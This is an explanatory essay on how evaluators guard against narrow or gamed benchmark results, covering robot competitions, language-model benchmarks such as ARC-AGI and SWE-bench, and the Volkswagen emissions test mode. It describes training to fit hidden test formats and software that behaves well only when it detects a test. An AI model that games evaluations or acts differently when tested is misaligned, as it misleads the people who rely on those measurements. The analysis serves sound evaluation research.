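The main objection to matching claims to evidence is that it lets developers choose a favourable subset after the test. A company could try its robot on every sort of door, find that it does well only on lever handles in bright corridors, and announce a 95% success rate on "well-lit lever-handled doors". Narrowing the claim in this way raises the reported score as much as testing only on those doors would have.

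A claim narrowed to fit the test results can still be wrong, because some of those results may be good by chance. Suppose a robot opens every type of door half the time, and a company tests it on 20 types, with ten attempts at each. There is about a two in three chance that at least one type will produce eight or more successes. If the company then limits its claim to that type, it will report a success rate of at least 80% when the true rate is 50%.

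Evaluators can prevent this by fixing the domain before testing, ideally to match where people will use the robot. If the results suggest a narrower domain, they can test that hypothesis on newly drawn doors. In the example, ten fresh attempts at the chosen type would produce eight or more successes only about one time in twenty. The extra trials cost money, but without them nobody can tell whether the company has found a real strength or was lucky.

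A strength that holds up in new trials justifies a narrow claim. Results from a favourable subset mislead people when the claim covers more than that subset, but a claim about "well-lit lever-handled doors" is explicitly limited to those doors. A robot that can open them may be sufficient for a hospital whose doors all have lever handles.

However, narrow claims make systems hard to compare. Suppose one robot opens 95% of lever-handled doors and 10% of others, while a second opens 80% of both. If each manufacturer chooses which doors its claim covers, a buyer might see 95% for the first robot and 80% for the second. In a city where 60% of doors have lever handles, the first robot would open only 61% of all doors (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10).

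Companies can solve this by also reporting results on a wider domain shared with their competitors, including the parts where their system does badly. They should still publish the success rate for each type of door, so buyers can work out the average for their own buildings. The hospital would then choose the first robot, even though it has the lower score across the city.

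## How robot evaluators guard against narrow success

Even if companies agree to report results on a shared domain, someone still has to choose the test doors, and developers who know the choice in advance can train on them. To prevent this, organizers of robot competitions and benchmarks have held back test objects, generated commands at random, built new scenes or let outsiders choose the tasks. The US standards agency instead publishes its tests and encourages everyone to practise them.

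### Objects that teams see at the last moment

In the 2017 Amazon Robotics Challenge, 16 teams built robots for two warehouse jobs. In the stow task, a robot had 15 minutes to move 20 objects from a cluttered tote into a storage system. In the pick task, it had 15 minutes to find 10 ordered items among 32 and put them in cardboard boxes.

In earlier years, teams knew all the items well before the event. *Cartman* (Morrison, Tow and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 2017 the organisers handed over the items 45 minutes before each run. Half came from a set of 40 that the teams already knew, and half were new. *Robotic Pick-and-Place of Novel Objects in Clutter with Multi-Affordance Grasping* (2017) gives the time as 30 minutes and reports that the MIT and Princeton team also received product images, weights and 3D scans. Robots earned bonus points for handling new items, according to *Design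 of a Multi-Modal End-Effector and Grasping System* (2017).

No team could spend months training on every test item or choose items that suited its robot, but teams could still train in the time they had. Morrison and colleagues photographed each new item in seven positions and used software to mark its outline, which took about seven minutes for the whole set. They then retrained their recognition network until shortly before the run. *Fast Object Learning and Dual-arm Coordination for Cluttered Stowing, Picking, and Packing* (2018), by the team that came second, says the late handover of items forced teams to develop new methods of recognising objects.

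The contest therefore tested whether a robot could handle an unfamiliar item after about half an hour of training on pictures of it. That is a reasonable test for a warehouse, where staff can photograph and weigh the stock. It is weaker evidence about a household robot, whose owner won't prepare it for every new kitchen gadget.

The teams had less chance to adapt their hardware. Morrison and colleagues designed their tools around the 40 known items, and their gripper opened to only 60 millimetres, the minimum those items required. If a new item had been too wide for the gripper and too porous for the suction cup, better recognition wouldn't have helped the robot pick it up.

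The top eight teams met in a final that combined the two jobs. Each team put 16 items in its storage system, and the judges rearranged them vigorously. The robot then had to stow 16 more items and pick ten. Morrison and colleagues' robot, Cartman, won with 272 points. It stowed 14 of the 16 items and picked all nine ordered items that were available. The other finalists scored between 20 and 235. Three of them had a higher grasp success rate than Cartman, which succeeded in 33 of 52 attempts (63%), but Cartman was good at detecting and correcting its failures.

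A single run is a small sample. Cartman's team had been only fifth after the separate picking and stowing rounds, according to AMTIL, an Australian manufacturing body. The trade magazine MMH reports that the MIT–Princeton team won the stow task with the only robot that stowed every item, but it came fifth in the final. Each finalist also received different items. Amazon tried to make them equally difficult, but chance may still have affected the ranking. Morrison and colleagues report one grasp rate for each team without separating known items from new ones, so readers can't tell how much harder the new items were.

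More runs would reduce the role of luck, but each would need new items, because an item stops being new once a team has seen it. Morrison and colleagues got a more precise figure by running Cartman for a whole day, during which it succeeded in 622 of 863 grasp attempts (72%), but this time they chose the 17 items themselves. They included a pair of scissors that accounted for 40% of the failed grasps, but left out a mesh cup that Cartman couldn't pick up when it lay on its side.

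### Random commands and an unfamiliar restaurant

RoboCup@Home, an annual competition for household robots, varies the instructions and surroundings as well as the objects. The current rulebook, *RoboCup@Home Rules & Regulations* (Hart, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026), describes an arena furnished like a typical apartment in the host country. The organisers may shift the furniture slightly between tests, and may move a chair or partly close a door during a test. They buy some of the objects locally, and robots may encounter objects that aren't on the official list. A team can borrow at most five objects at a time for training, for up to an hour.

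These rules make it risky to rely on fixed positions or a fixed set of objects. But teams have one or two days to set up in the arena and can map it during that time. All the doors have handles, so success in the arena is no evidence that a robot can turn a round knob.

In the General Purpose Service Robot test, each robot has seven minutes to carry out three spoken commands. The organisers generate the commands with an official program and keep them secret until the test. A language model then rewords each one. For example, "get me a coke from the kitchen" might become an instruction to go to the kitchen, find a coke and bring it back. If the robot doesn't understand, its team can request a simpler version but loses 30 points.

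Random commands prevent a team from preparing just three routines. They also expose a robot that ignores its instructions, because different commands require different actions. However, the program that generates the commands is public, so teams can practise on as many of them as they like. A good result is evidence that a robot can handle the kinds of command the program produces, but weaker evidence that it can handle other requests. Similarly, LIBERO scores were a good guide to performance only from starting positions like those its official generator produced.

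A robot can also score highly by understanding commands without completing them. At the German Open in 2026, the University of Bonn's robot understood all three commands and demonstrated a plan for them, but carried out only parts of two in the time allowed. Under Hart and colleagues' rules, a robot can earn 540 of the test's 1,490 points for understanding and planning alone.

In the kitchen test, a team can choose easier instances. It can replace two of the objects on the dining table with two from a side table, where the organisers put common products that the rulebook names in advance, such as a red Pringles can. The team loses at most 80 of 3,515 points for this, but the score sheet records the choice, so readers can take it into account.

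The restaurant test takes robots outside the arena to a real restaurant, open for business if possible. The organisers keep the location secret until the test starts and disqualify any team that maps it beforehand. The robot has 15 minutes to notice waving customers, take their orders, fetch the items from the bar and serve them.

A team can't tailor its robot to that restaurant's layout, lighting or furniture. The orders are more predictable, because they contain only food and drink from the standard list of objects. Committee members or people from other teams also play the customers at three or more of the tables. If all the teams visit the same restaurant, the comparison is fair, but the results cover only one restaurant.

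To hold a RoboCup@Home test outside the arena, the organisers have to find a willing venue with room for a queue of robots, and a committee member has to follow each robot, ready to press its emergency stop. Tests in the arena are easier to repeat. For 2026, the competition changed its format so that all teams do the same four arena tests each day, which gives each team more runs.

### New scenes and controlled changes

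Competitions change so many things at once that it is hard to tell why a robot failed. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to change conditions separately. Their benchmark, RoboLab-120, has 120 tabletop tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl. They tested five policies whose final training used DROID's recordings of a real arm. None of the policies had been trained in the simulator.

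This prevents developers from raising a score by training under conditions close to those of the test, and it is one form of the training-data limit that Jiang and colleagues recommend. Each policy made ten attempts at each task, or 1,200 in total.

| Policy | Success on RoboLab-120 |
|---|---|
| π0.5 | 28.0% |
| π0-FAST | 15.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 7.2% |
| π0 | 5.0% |
| PaliGemma | 3.4% |

Versions of π0.5 trained on LIBERO succeed in about 97% of attempts on that benchmark. LIBERO and RoboLab contain different tasks, so the gap between results on the two doesn't come only from unfamiliar instances. Agents built on GPT-6 Astra have since beaten all five of these policies on RoboLab.

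The average also depends on the mix of tasks. π0.5 succeeded in 65.7% of attempts on the seven tasks that involved counting, but in only 21.0% on the 29 that involved spatial relations. When Yang and colleagues made the instructions vaguer, its overall success fell from 28.0% to 15.3%. π0.5 succeeded in about 20% of attempts at seven-step tasks, but never at tasks slightly shorter or longer. The 20% figure was mostly due to one repetitive task, putting cubes and blocks in a bin, so it doesn't show that π0.5 is good at seven-step tasks.

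To find out which conditions mattered most, the researchers took two easy tasks and varied features such as the lighting and the position of each camera. They then estimated p(θ | success), the distribution of a feature θ among the successful attempts. By Bayes' rule,

p(θ | success) ∝ P(success | θ) × p(θ).

If the trials cover all values of θ equally, p(θ) is constant, and the curve has the same shape as the success rate. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of attempts when its wrist camera is less than 2 centimetres out of place, and in 20% when it is 2 to 4 centimetres out. With equal numbers of trials in each range, 80% of the successes will come from the smaller displacements. A flat curve would mean that moving the camera did not affect the success rate.

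The curves showed that success depended heavily on keeping the wrist camera near its usual position. These are the success rates of the two best policies under some of the changes:

| What changed | π0.5 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Dim light | 90% | 70% |
| Background | 85% | 70% |
| Texture of the table | 87.5% | 60% |
| Objects moved, within 10 cm | 95% | 55% |
| Objects moved, within 30 cm | 62.5% | 35% |
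| External camera moved | 85% | 45% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60% | 25% |

Yang and colleagues' description of the policies as robust to lighting, with success rates of 90–100%, is true of π0.5 but not of π0, which succeeded in 70% of attempts in dim light and in none with moving shadows. An engineer could use such results to decide what to fix first, but they come from two simple tasks and may not apply to harder ones.

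The 120 tasks are public, so developers could eventually fit their policies to them. RoboLab can therefore generate more. A language model proposes a layout for a theme such as "messy counter", a second program finds positions where the objects don't overlap, and a physics simulation checks that nothing falls over. If something falls, the language model receives a description of the problem and tries again.

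Generating a scene takes minutes, whereas rebuilding a real one in simulation can take an hour. Generated scenes are still limited by the simulator. RoboLab focuses on rigid objects on tables, so it provides little evidence about folding clothes, handling cables or any other job that requires careful control of force.

### Letting other laboratories choose the tasks

Having other people choose the test instances also keeps developers from relying on their favourites. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) organised evaluations at seven academic institutions with the same type of robot arm. A central server picks two policies at random. An evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs both policies from closely matched starting conditions, without knowing which is which. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, says which they preferred and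 explains why. The next comparison can involve a completely different task.

The Bradley–Terry model is a standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking. It gives each policy a strength θ and sets the chance that policy A beats policy B at σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If A is one unit stronger, it should win about 73% of the time.

This model treats the difference between two policies as the same on every task, which is wrong if each policy covers different tasks. A policy that is excellent with drawers and poor at everything else will win or lose according to what evaluators ask it to do. Atreya and colleagues therefore assume that the tasks fall into several hidden groups:

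P(A beats B) = Σₜ νₜ × σ(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τₜ) × [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,t − τₜ)].

Here νₜ is the share of comparisons in group t, τₜ is the group's difficulty, and ψ_A,t is how much better or worse A does on that group than expected from its overall strength. Within each group, the formula multiplies the chance that A does well by the chance that B does badly. If the tasks are very easy or very hard for both policies, the product is close to zero, so the comparison does little to show which policy is better. The researchers estimate all these values from the preferences alone.

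To check the method, evaluators ran all seven policies in the study on every task. This produced 4,284 attempts across the 612 comparisons, and the average progress scores provided a reference ranking. Rankings from the pairwise comparisons matched this reference more closely than the ranking from a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

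That check favours RoboArena because the reference ranking came from the same sessions, tasks and rooms. It shows that testing two policies at a time can produce nearly the same ranking as testing all seven, but not whether that ranking would hold in people's homes.

Blind testing at several sites makes it hard for a developer to pick convenient tasks or report only the best runs. It also adds differences in lighting, furniture and objects that one laboratory might not think to vary. But the evaluators don't draw their tasks at random from a list of household jobs. They may choose tasks that suit the objects they have or that they expect at least one policy to manage. The shares νₜ depend on these choices, and a household might need a different mix of tasks.

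A buyer also can't learn from a ranking how often a policy succeeds, since the best of seven could still fail most of the time. Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but preferred one of them, for instance because it moved more confidently. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting rankings by both progress score and preference.

Developers run their policies on their own servers, which lets them keep their models private. But a developer could change the policy between comparisons, or train on the camera images that the servers receive during tests. Atreya and colleagues haven't tested how well the system withstands deliberately false ratings from evaluators.

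RoboArena's main drawback is the time it takes on real robots. To share the work, it gives a laboratory one comparison involving its own policy for each comparison the laboratory runs for the network. It also isn't designed to vary one condition at a time, so Atreya and colleagues see it as a complement to smaller controlled studies.

RoboArena can help researchers check a simulated benchmark. Yang and colleagues compared four policies with results on both RoboLab-120 and RoboArena and found the same ranking on each (a rank correlation of 1.00). Two rankings of four policies would match by chance one time in 24, so this evidence is encouraging but limited. The correlation between the scores, which also reflects the size of the gaps between policies, was 0.68. The results give some support to using RoboLab to predict which policy will do better on a real arm, but they don't show that π0.5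 would succeed at 28% of real tasks.

### Tests that everyone may practise

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, leads the development of more than 50 test methods for remotely operated robots, such as those that bomb technicians use. According to NIST's *Ground Robot Tests*, each method specifies an apparatus that people can build cheaply anywhere in the world, a procedure, a performance measure and what counts as a fault. The tests "are not intended to surprise anybody", and NIST encourages developers and operators to practise them.

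Testers make the apparatus harder in steps and add difficult conditions one at a time. In the underwater tests, for example, NIST starts with clear water and then introduces turbulence, darkness or murky water. A buyer can see how far each robot gets and which conditions cause trouble.

Testers run up to 10, 20 or 30 repetitions, depending on how many failures occur. They typically aim for 80% confidence that the robot is at least 80% reliable. A robot meets this standard with no failures in 10 repetitions, at most one in 20, or at most three in 30, by the same calculation that required 29 straight successes for the stricter standard in the door example.

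Repeated attempts at the same instance are a good way to measure reliability on a particular apparatus, though they would be poor support for a claim about stairs or doors in general. Practice helps because it rules out unfamiliarity as the cause of failure. If a robot still fails with an expert operator from its manufacturer, it probably can't do the task. The expert's result also gives trainees a target. For instance, an operator who completes tasks at 40–79% of the expert's rate might count as "proficient".

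NIST intends results from different sites to be comparable, but not everyone accepts that they are. Norton (2025), in *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement*, quotes the view that nobody can reproduce a robot setup exactly and that "absolute performance numbers on a benchmark task are meaningless". Norton also describes RB2, a benchmark in which each laboratory reproduces the other's method and compares the two on its own robot. RoboArena similarly compares policies within a session. Such comparisons make a ranking more trustworthy, but a buyer whose robot must climb a 20-centimetre step still needs an absolute measurement.

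A test that operators openly practise for is sound if the claim is limited to the test apparatus. "With its maker's best operator, this robot climbed the standard stairs ten times out of ten" remains true however much the operator practised. To extend the claim to stairs in damaged buildings, a buyer needs evidence of how results on the apparatus relate to results in the field.

There is some reason to expect a remotely operated robot's performance in the test to carry over to the field, because its motors and tracks are the same in both places and a human operator can adapt to a new staircase. An autonomous robot might fail on stairs of the same height as those in the test because they are a different colour. Evidence that the test predicts how well remotely operated robots work in the field therefore doesn't show that it does so for autonomous ones.

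Buyers have used NIST's ground-robot tests to specify more than $60 million of purchases. This shows that buyers find the tests useful, but it isn't evidence that the scores predict field performance. In a similar kind of test, robots work with standard components on a task board. NIST warns that results on any one board can't fully describe a system's performance, and recommends using several boards and other benchmarks.

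### A baseline for humanoid robots

The difference between remotely operated and autonomous robots matters for NIST's *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*. This April 2026 proposal describes a small set of movement and handling tasks that people would expect any commercially available humanoid to manage. Most of the tasks come from NIST's existing tests. They include working in confined spaces and combining walking with handling objects, and they require a little reasoning.

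NIST designed the tests for the DARPA Robotics Challenge in 2013–2014 and says it was the last rigorous comparison of humanoids. The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026) quotes Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International, who says there is still no agreed way to measure what these robots can do and that marketing videos have filled the gap. A shared set of tasks would at least prevent each company from choosing its own.

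NIST plans to publish the designs and 3D models of the apparatus so that developers can train robots on real or virtual copies. It will also give some manufacturers a free apparatus, and they can run the tests themselves or send their robots to NIST or another test site. NIST intends to combine the results to show the state of the field, under agreements that can keep a company's identity confidential. The proposal was still open for comment, including on whether the tasks are demanding enough.

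A learned policy could pass a test after training on thousands of simulated copies of the apparatus, but fail on a different shelf or staircase. Such training doesn't always produce a narrow skill, since the policy in *Video2DoorTraversal* could also open doors similar to the one it had practised on. But buyers can't tell from a pass alone whether a policy's skill is narrow. A failure would be more informative, because a robot that can't complete basic tasks after so much practice is unlikely to manage them elsewhere.

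NIST could make a pass more informative by adding a few unpublished variations, with different surfaces, dimensions and objects, and having an outside tester run them. The published apparatus would remain useful for practice and for comparing robots. Companies would also need to report every official attempt, because a company that tests its own robot could otherwise repeat the test until the robot passed.

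### Combining the guards

The table compares the guards by the problem that each one addresses.

| Guard | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld objects (Amazon) | Months of training on the test objects | Last-minute training and luck in a single run | New objects for every run |
| Random commands (RoboCup@Home) | Preparing a few known commands | Requests that the generator never produces | Referees and time in the arena |
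| Unfamiliar restaurant (RoboCup@Home) | Fitting a robot to the arena | Familiar objects and only one restaurant | Finding and supervising a real venue |
| New simulated scenes (RoboLab) | Training in the test environment | Differences between simulation and reality | Building a realistic simulator |
| Independent evaluators (RoboArena) | Developers choosing the tasks | Evaluators' own preferences | Time on real robots at many sites |
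| Practised apparatus (NIST) | Each company designing its own test | Fitting a robot to the apparatus | Repeated trials and collecting field results |

None of these methods randomly samples the homes or workplaces where people will use the robots. Estimating coverage still requires a random sample, as in the earlier example of a test with 46 office doors. If a robot did badly in such a test, its developers could make controlled changes in a simulator to help find out why.

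## The same problem in language models and car emissions tests

Several robot competitions keep the test objects secret until shortly before the test. Developers of language models usually take a similar precaution by testing a model on questions it didn't see in training. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (October 2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that for some models this precaution made almost no difference to the score.

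### New questions of a familiar kind

Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each question several times and the training program rewards correct final answers. They started with two small models from the Qwen family, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each of four benchmarks, they trained one copy of each model on the benchmark's training questions and another on the test questions themselves. They then gave both copies the test questions. MATH, GSM8K and DeepScaler contain mathematics problems, and HeadQA contains questions from Spanish medical exams. These are the results for the larger model:

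| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on the training questions | Trained on the test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.1% | 91.8% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 44.7% | 42.6% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 75.1% | 75.6% |

The researchers use the *oracle performance gap*, (T − R)/T, to measure the advantage of having seen the test. T is the score of the copy trained on the test questions, and R is the score of the copy trained on the training questions. For HeadQA, the gap is (75.6 − 75.1)/75.6, or 0.7%. Across both models and all four benchmarks, it ranges from −5.1% to 1.5%.

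People usually keep test questions secret because they expect a model that has seen them to have an unfair advantage. Here, seeing them gave no advantage, so Chen and colleagues conclude that unseen questions are no longer enough to test generalisation. If practising on either set of questions helps equally, the two sets are probably very alike, and a high score could come from a skill that works only on questions of that kind.

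The result can also be read more favourably. The copy trained on the MATH test questions still got a quarter of them wrong, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers. A student who gained as much from practice papers as from seeing the exam would have learned something that carries over to new questions. As with the exams Mancoridis and colleagues discussed, the score is therefore still an estimate of how well the model does on more questions from the same source. Chen and colleagues' result matters for broader claims, such as "this model can reason mathematically".

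For contrast, the researchers also trained models to imitate written solutions. The larger model scored 42.0% on MATH after imitating solutions to the training questions, compared with 64.2% for a copy trained on the test questions. Both scores are below the 68.8% it achieved before imitation training, so this isn't a clean comparison between a method that generalises and one that doesn't.

Chen and colleagues propose three changes to benchmarks. The first is to report scores separately by difficulty. They trained five copies of the larger model, each on a different difficulty level of MATH, and the copies' average scores across all levels ranged only from 78.6% to 80.1%. On the hardest level, however, the copy trained on the easiest questions scored 52%, the same as before training, while the copy trained on the hardest scored 64%. The 64% may be inflated, because the researchers tested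 that copy on the same hard questions it was trained on.

They also want benchmarks to include questions that are increasingly unlike the training questions. They trained a model on 2,000 closely related mathematics problems, then tested it on five groups of 80 problems, each further in meaning from the training set than the last. The trained model beat the untrained one by 17.5 percentage points on the nearest group and lost to it by 2.5 points on the furthest. The researchers take this reversal as evidence that narrow training can be harmful, but 2.5 points is only two questions out of 80. The benefit of training had, however, disappeared by the second group, where the two models differed by less than one point.

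Their third proposal, questions that contradict what the model has learned, is a form of rewriting the test.

### Clues in the wording

Questions a model has never seen can also share clues with its training questions. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (2024), Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues looked for such clues in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' body language. Earlier researchers had found that BERT, a language model from 2018, could answer questions about arguments by relying on words such as "not". When they rewrote the questions so that these words no longer indicated the right answer, BERT's accuracy fell sharply.

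Pacchiardi and colleagues trained simple programs to predict the answer to each question, mostly from counts of its words and pairs of words. Such programs can't follow an argument or understand a metaphor. The researchers measured the programs' success with Cohen's κ, which is (accuracy − accuracy from guessing)/(1 − accuracy from guessing). On a benchmark with equal numbers of "true" and "false" answers, 60% accuracy gives a κ of (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.2. The programs scored above 0.2 on several benchmarks and did no better than guessing on others.

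A benchmark can contain clues that language models don't use, so Pacchiardi and colleagues compared models' scores on two groups of questions: those the word-counting programs had answered correctly and those they had answered incorrectly. Some models did better on the first group, as they would if they used the same clues. But there were exceptions in both directions, and the researchers call the evidence inconclusive.

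Such clues carry over poorly to new material. In the General Scales study, word summaries failed to predict models' success on new benchmarks. Benchmark designers can remove a clue by balancing the questions so that, for example, "not" appears equally often with each answer.

### Rewriting the questions

Evaluators can also generate new versions of a question by changing its names or numbers and recalculating the answer. A model that has memorised "36" as the answer to a question about apples will fail when the question is about 15 pears. Ball and colleagues found that GPT-4 counted less accurately even when they only replaced "mango" and "peach" with less common words.

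A harder test changes the rule that a question depends on. Chen and colleagues rewrote some MATH problems so that each stated a false mathematical rule, and counted an answer as correct only if the model applied that rule. For example, a problem might state that addition comes before multiplication, which makes 2 + 3 × 4 equal to 20 instead of 14. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the rewritten ones, and the smaller model's from 64.2% to 36.0%. In the paper's example, the model used the usual order of operations instead of the new one.

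Chen and colleagues describe this as reciting instead of reasoning, which is too strong for a model that still got 41.2% right. They don't report how the models did on these problems before reinforcement learning, so the cause could be what the models learned much earlier. They also don't report how people did, and many people would sometimes slip back into the usual order of operations after decades of using it. Both models are much weaker than current ones.

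Rewritten questions protect well against memorised answers, but developers can use the same methods to generate huge numbers of practice questions for training. RoboCup@Home has the same weakness because its command generator is public. Some evaluators therefore hide their tests and also try to make them different in kind from anything published.

### Hidden puzzles

The ARC-AGI series has relied on hidden tests since 2019. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old solutions shouldn't help. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that ARC-AGI-2 has 120 fully private puzzles for the final scores of its annual competition. Another 120 are "semi-private", because testing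 commercial models means sending the puzzles to the companies' servers.

These precautions seemed to work for several years. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles, and the best team in 2024 reached 53.5%. Some results also proved inflated when tested on the private sets. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the puzzles, found that scores typically dropped by 10–20% between public and private sets, though only 13 of the 66 papers it covered reported scores on both.

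By late 2025, however, Chollet and colleagues had concluded that models could fit themselves to the hidden puzzles without seeing them. Their evidence came from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the puzzles as grids of digits, with instructions that didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours. In its written reasoning, the model still called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those digits. It had evidently learned a lot about the format during training. The researchers can't tell whether this was intentional or how much it raised the score.

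*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the next version, explains how a developer could exploit the similarity between public and hidden puzzles. A model invents new puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most hidden puzzles would resemble ones the model has practised. The model would become skilled at ARC puzzles, but they would no longer test how well it solves unfamiliar problems.

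ARC-AGI-3 therefore uses games with no instructions, and its designers aim to make the private games different in kind from the public ones. They consider two games probably too similar if a single program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

In an early experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game using software that people had written to help with that game, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. With the same software, it scored zero on an unfamiliar game.

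ARC-AGI-3 scores agents on efficiency as well as completion. Each completed level scores (human actions ÷ AI actions)², capped at 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. Later levels count for more. An agent that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as that player on each would score 25%.

In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the series, now lists 100% for GPT-6.2. The table compares three models' best listed scores with their scores on the standard harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports these scores from results released on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon got their higher scores with harnesses that preserve the model's reasoning between moves.

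| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The choice of harness has been controversial since OpenAI raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 7.8% to 38.3% by changing two settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's view that general settings are fair if every customer can use them, but software custom-made for the benchmark is not. The distinction is sensible because people who use the model for other work will also have the general settings.

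The games were private, so these scores are strong evidence that leading models can work out unfamiliar games of this type. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It is less clear how far the skill extends to other types of game, because developers have known the format since March and could have trained models on similar games.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, nearly four times the previous record. But its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, a separate private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In one puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning considers this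 consistent with training on that genre of game, although no one can tell from the results what data Anthropic used. Testing the newest models on Witness would show whether the gap has closed since.

Hiding the tests has therefore protected the individual puzzles better than the format. The organisers have to keep inventing new formats and plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Results on a hidden set are still more informative than results on a public one, because nobody can prepare for its exact contents.

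### Familiar code and faulty grading

Automatic graders in software benchmarks can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming problems described earlier, gives a model a description of each problem and checks its solution with tests the model can't see. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 of the problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. It found serious faults in the tests or the description for at least 59.4% of them.

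In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected solutions that worked. A test might require a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for. The faulty problems amount to about 82 of the full 500. A model that failed all of those would score at most 84%, however good its code was.

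Familiarity with the code, by contrast, raises scores. The 500 problems come from only 12 Python projects, and nearly half come from one, the web framework Django. A model trained on public code will have seen a lot of Django, including documentation, discussions and examples of its use. This helps it solve Django problems even if it has never seen the particular fix. A company that uses Django would benefit from that knowledge, but one with millions of lines of private code in another language shouldn't expect the same success rate.

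These flaws need different remedies. Correcting the tests would stop the benchmark from rejecting good solutions, but models would still be just as familiar with the projects. Writing new Django problems would expose a model that had memorised old fixes, but not one that depended on knowing Django. To find out how much familiarity matters, evaluators need problems of similar difficulty from projects the model hasn't seen, with tests that accept any working solution.

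Leaked fixes make faulty grading harder to detect. A model that has memorized the original fix has also memorized the function name that the test requires, so it can pass where an equally good programmer who hasn't seen the fix would fail. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommends that other developers do the same.

### An average over uneven work

Even with good tests and accurate grading, an average can hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for coding agents that work for the company's researchers. On their own, the agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

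As with the robot and its doors, the average success rate depends on the mix. If 80% of a team's tasks are monitoring and the rest are serving code, its agents will succeed at about 68% of them. If only 20% are monitoring, they will succeed at about 36%.

The mix can also distort a trend. OpenAI estimates that the success rate across all kinds of task that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The company warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's Spanish-language report (2026). In the two-task example, increasing the share of monitoring from 20% to 40% would raise the average from 36% to 47%, even if the agents hadn't improved.

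The opposite can happen if people give better agents harder work. Suppose the success rate rises from 79% to 85% for monitoring and from 25% to 35% for serving code, while monitoring's share of the tasks falls from 60% to 30%. The average success rate drops from 57% to 50%, although the agents have improved at both kinds of task.

OpenAI's agents have probably improved. Estimated success on tasks of four to eight hours also rose, from 13% to 35%, and a change in which tasks people delegate would have to be large to explain both increases. To measure the improvement, the company could weight each month's success rates by a fixed mix of tasks, or give old and new agents the same tasks.

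Reporting results by broad category reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because each category still covers many kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives completion rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These figures also cover only tasks that somebody chose to give to an agent, and researchers may keep for themselves the tasks they expect it to fail.

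### Volkswagen's test mode

These problems can arise without anyone intending them, but in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, engineers deliberately made cars perform well only in the test. For US emissions approval, a driver follows a published schedule of speeds while the car runs on a *dynamometer*, a set of rollers that lets its wheels turn in place. The fixed schedule makes results comparable but also makes the test easy to recognise.

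On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued Volkswagen a notice of violation covering about 482,000 diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015. According to the notice, the cars' software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched the official test, the software ran what Volkswagen called the "dyno calibration", and the car met the emissions limits. At other times it switched to a "road calibration", which made the emissions controls less effective.

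On the road, depending on the type of driving, the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the compliant level of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and harm the lungs.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. In 2014, they reported high emissions from two Volkswagen models. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. When California's Air Resources Board tested updated cars, it found that their emissions on the road were still too high.

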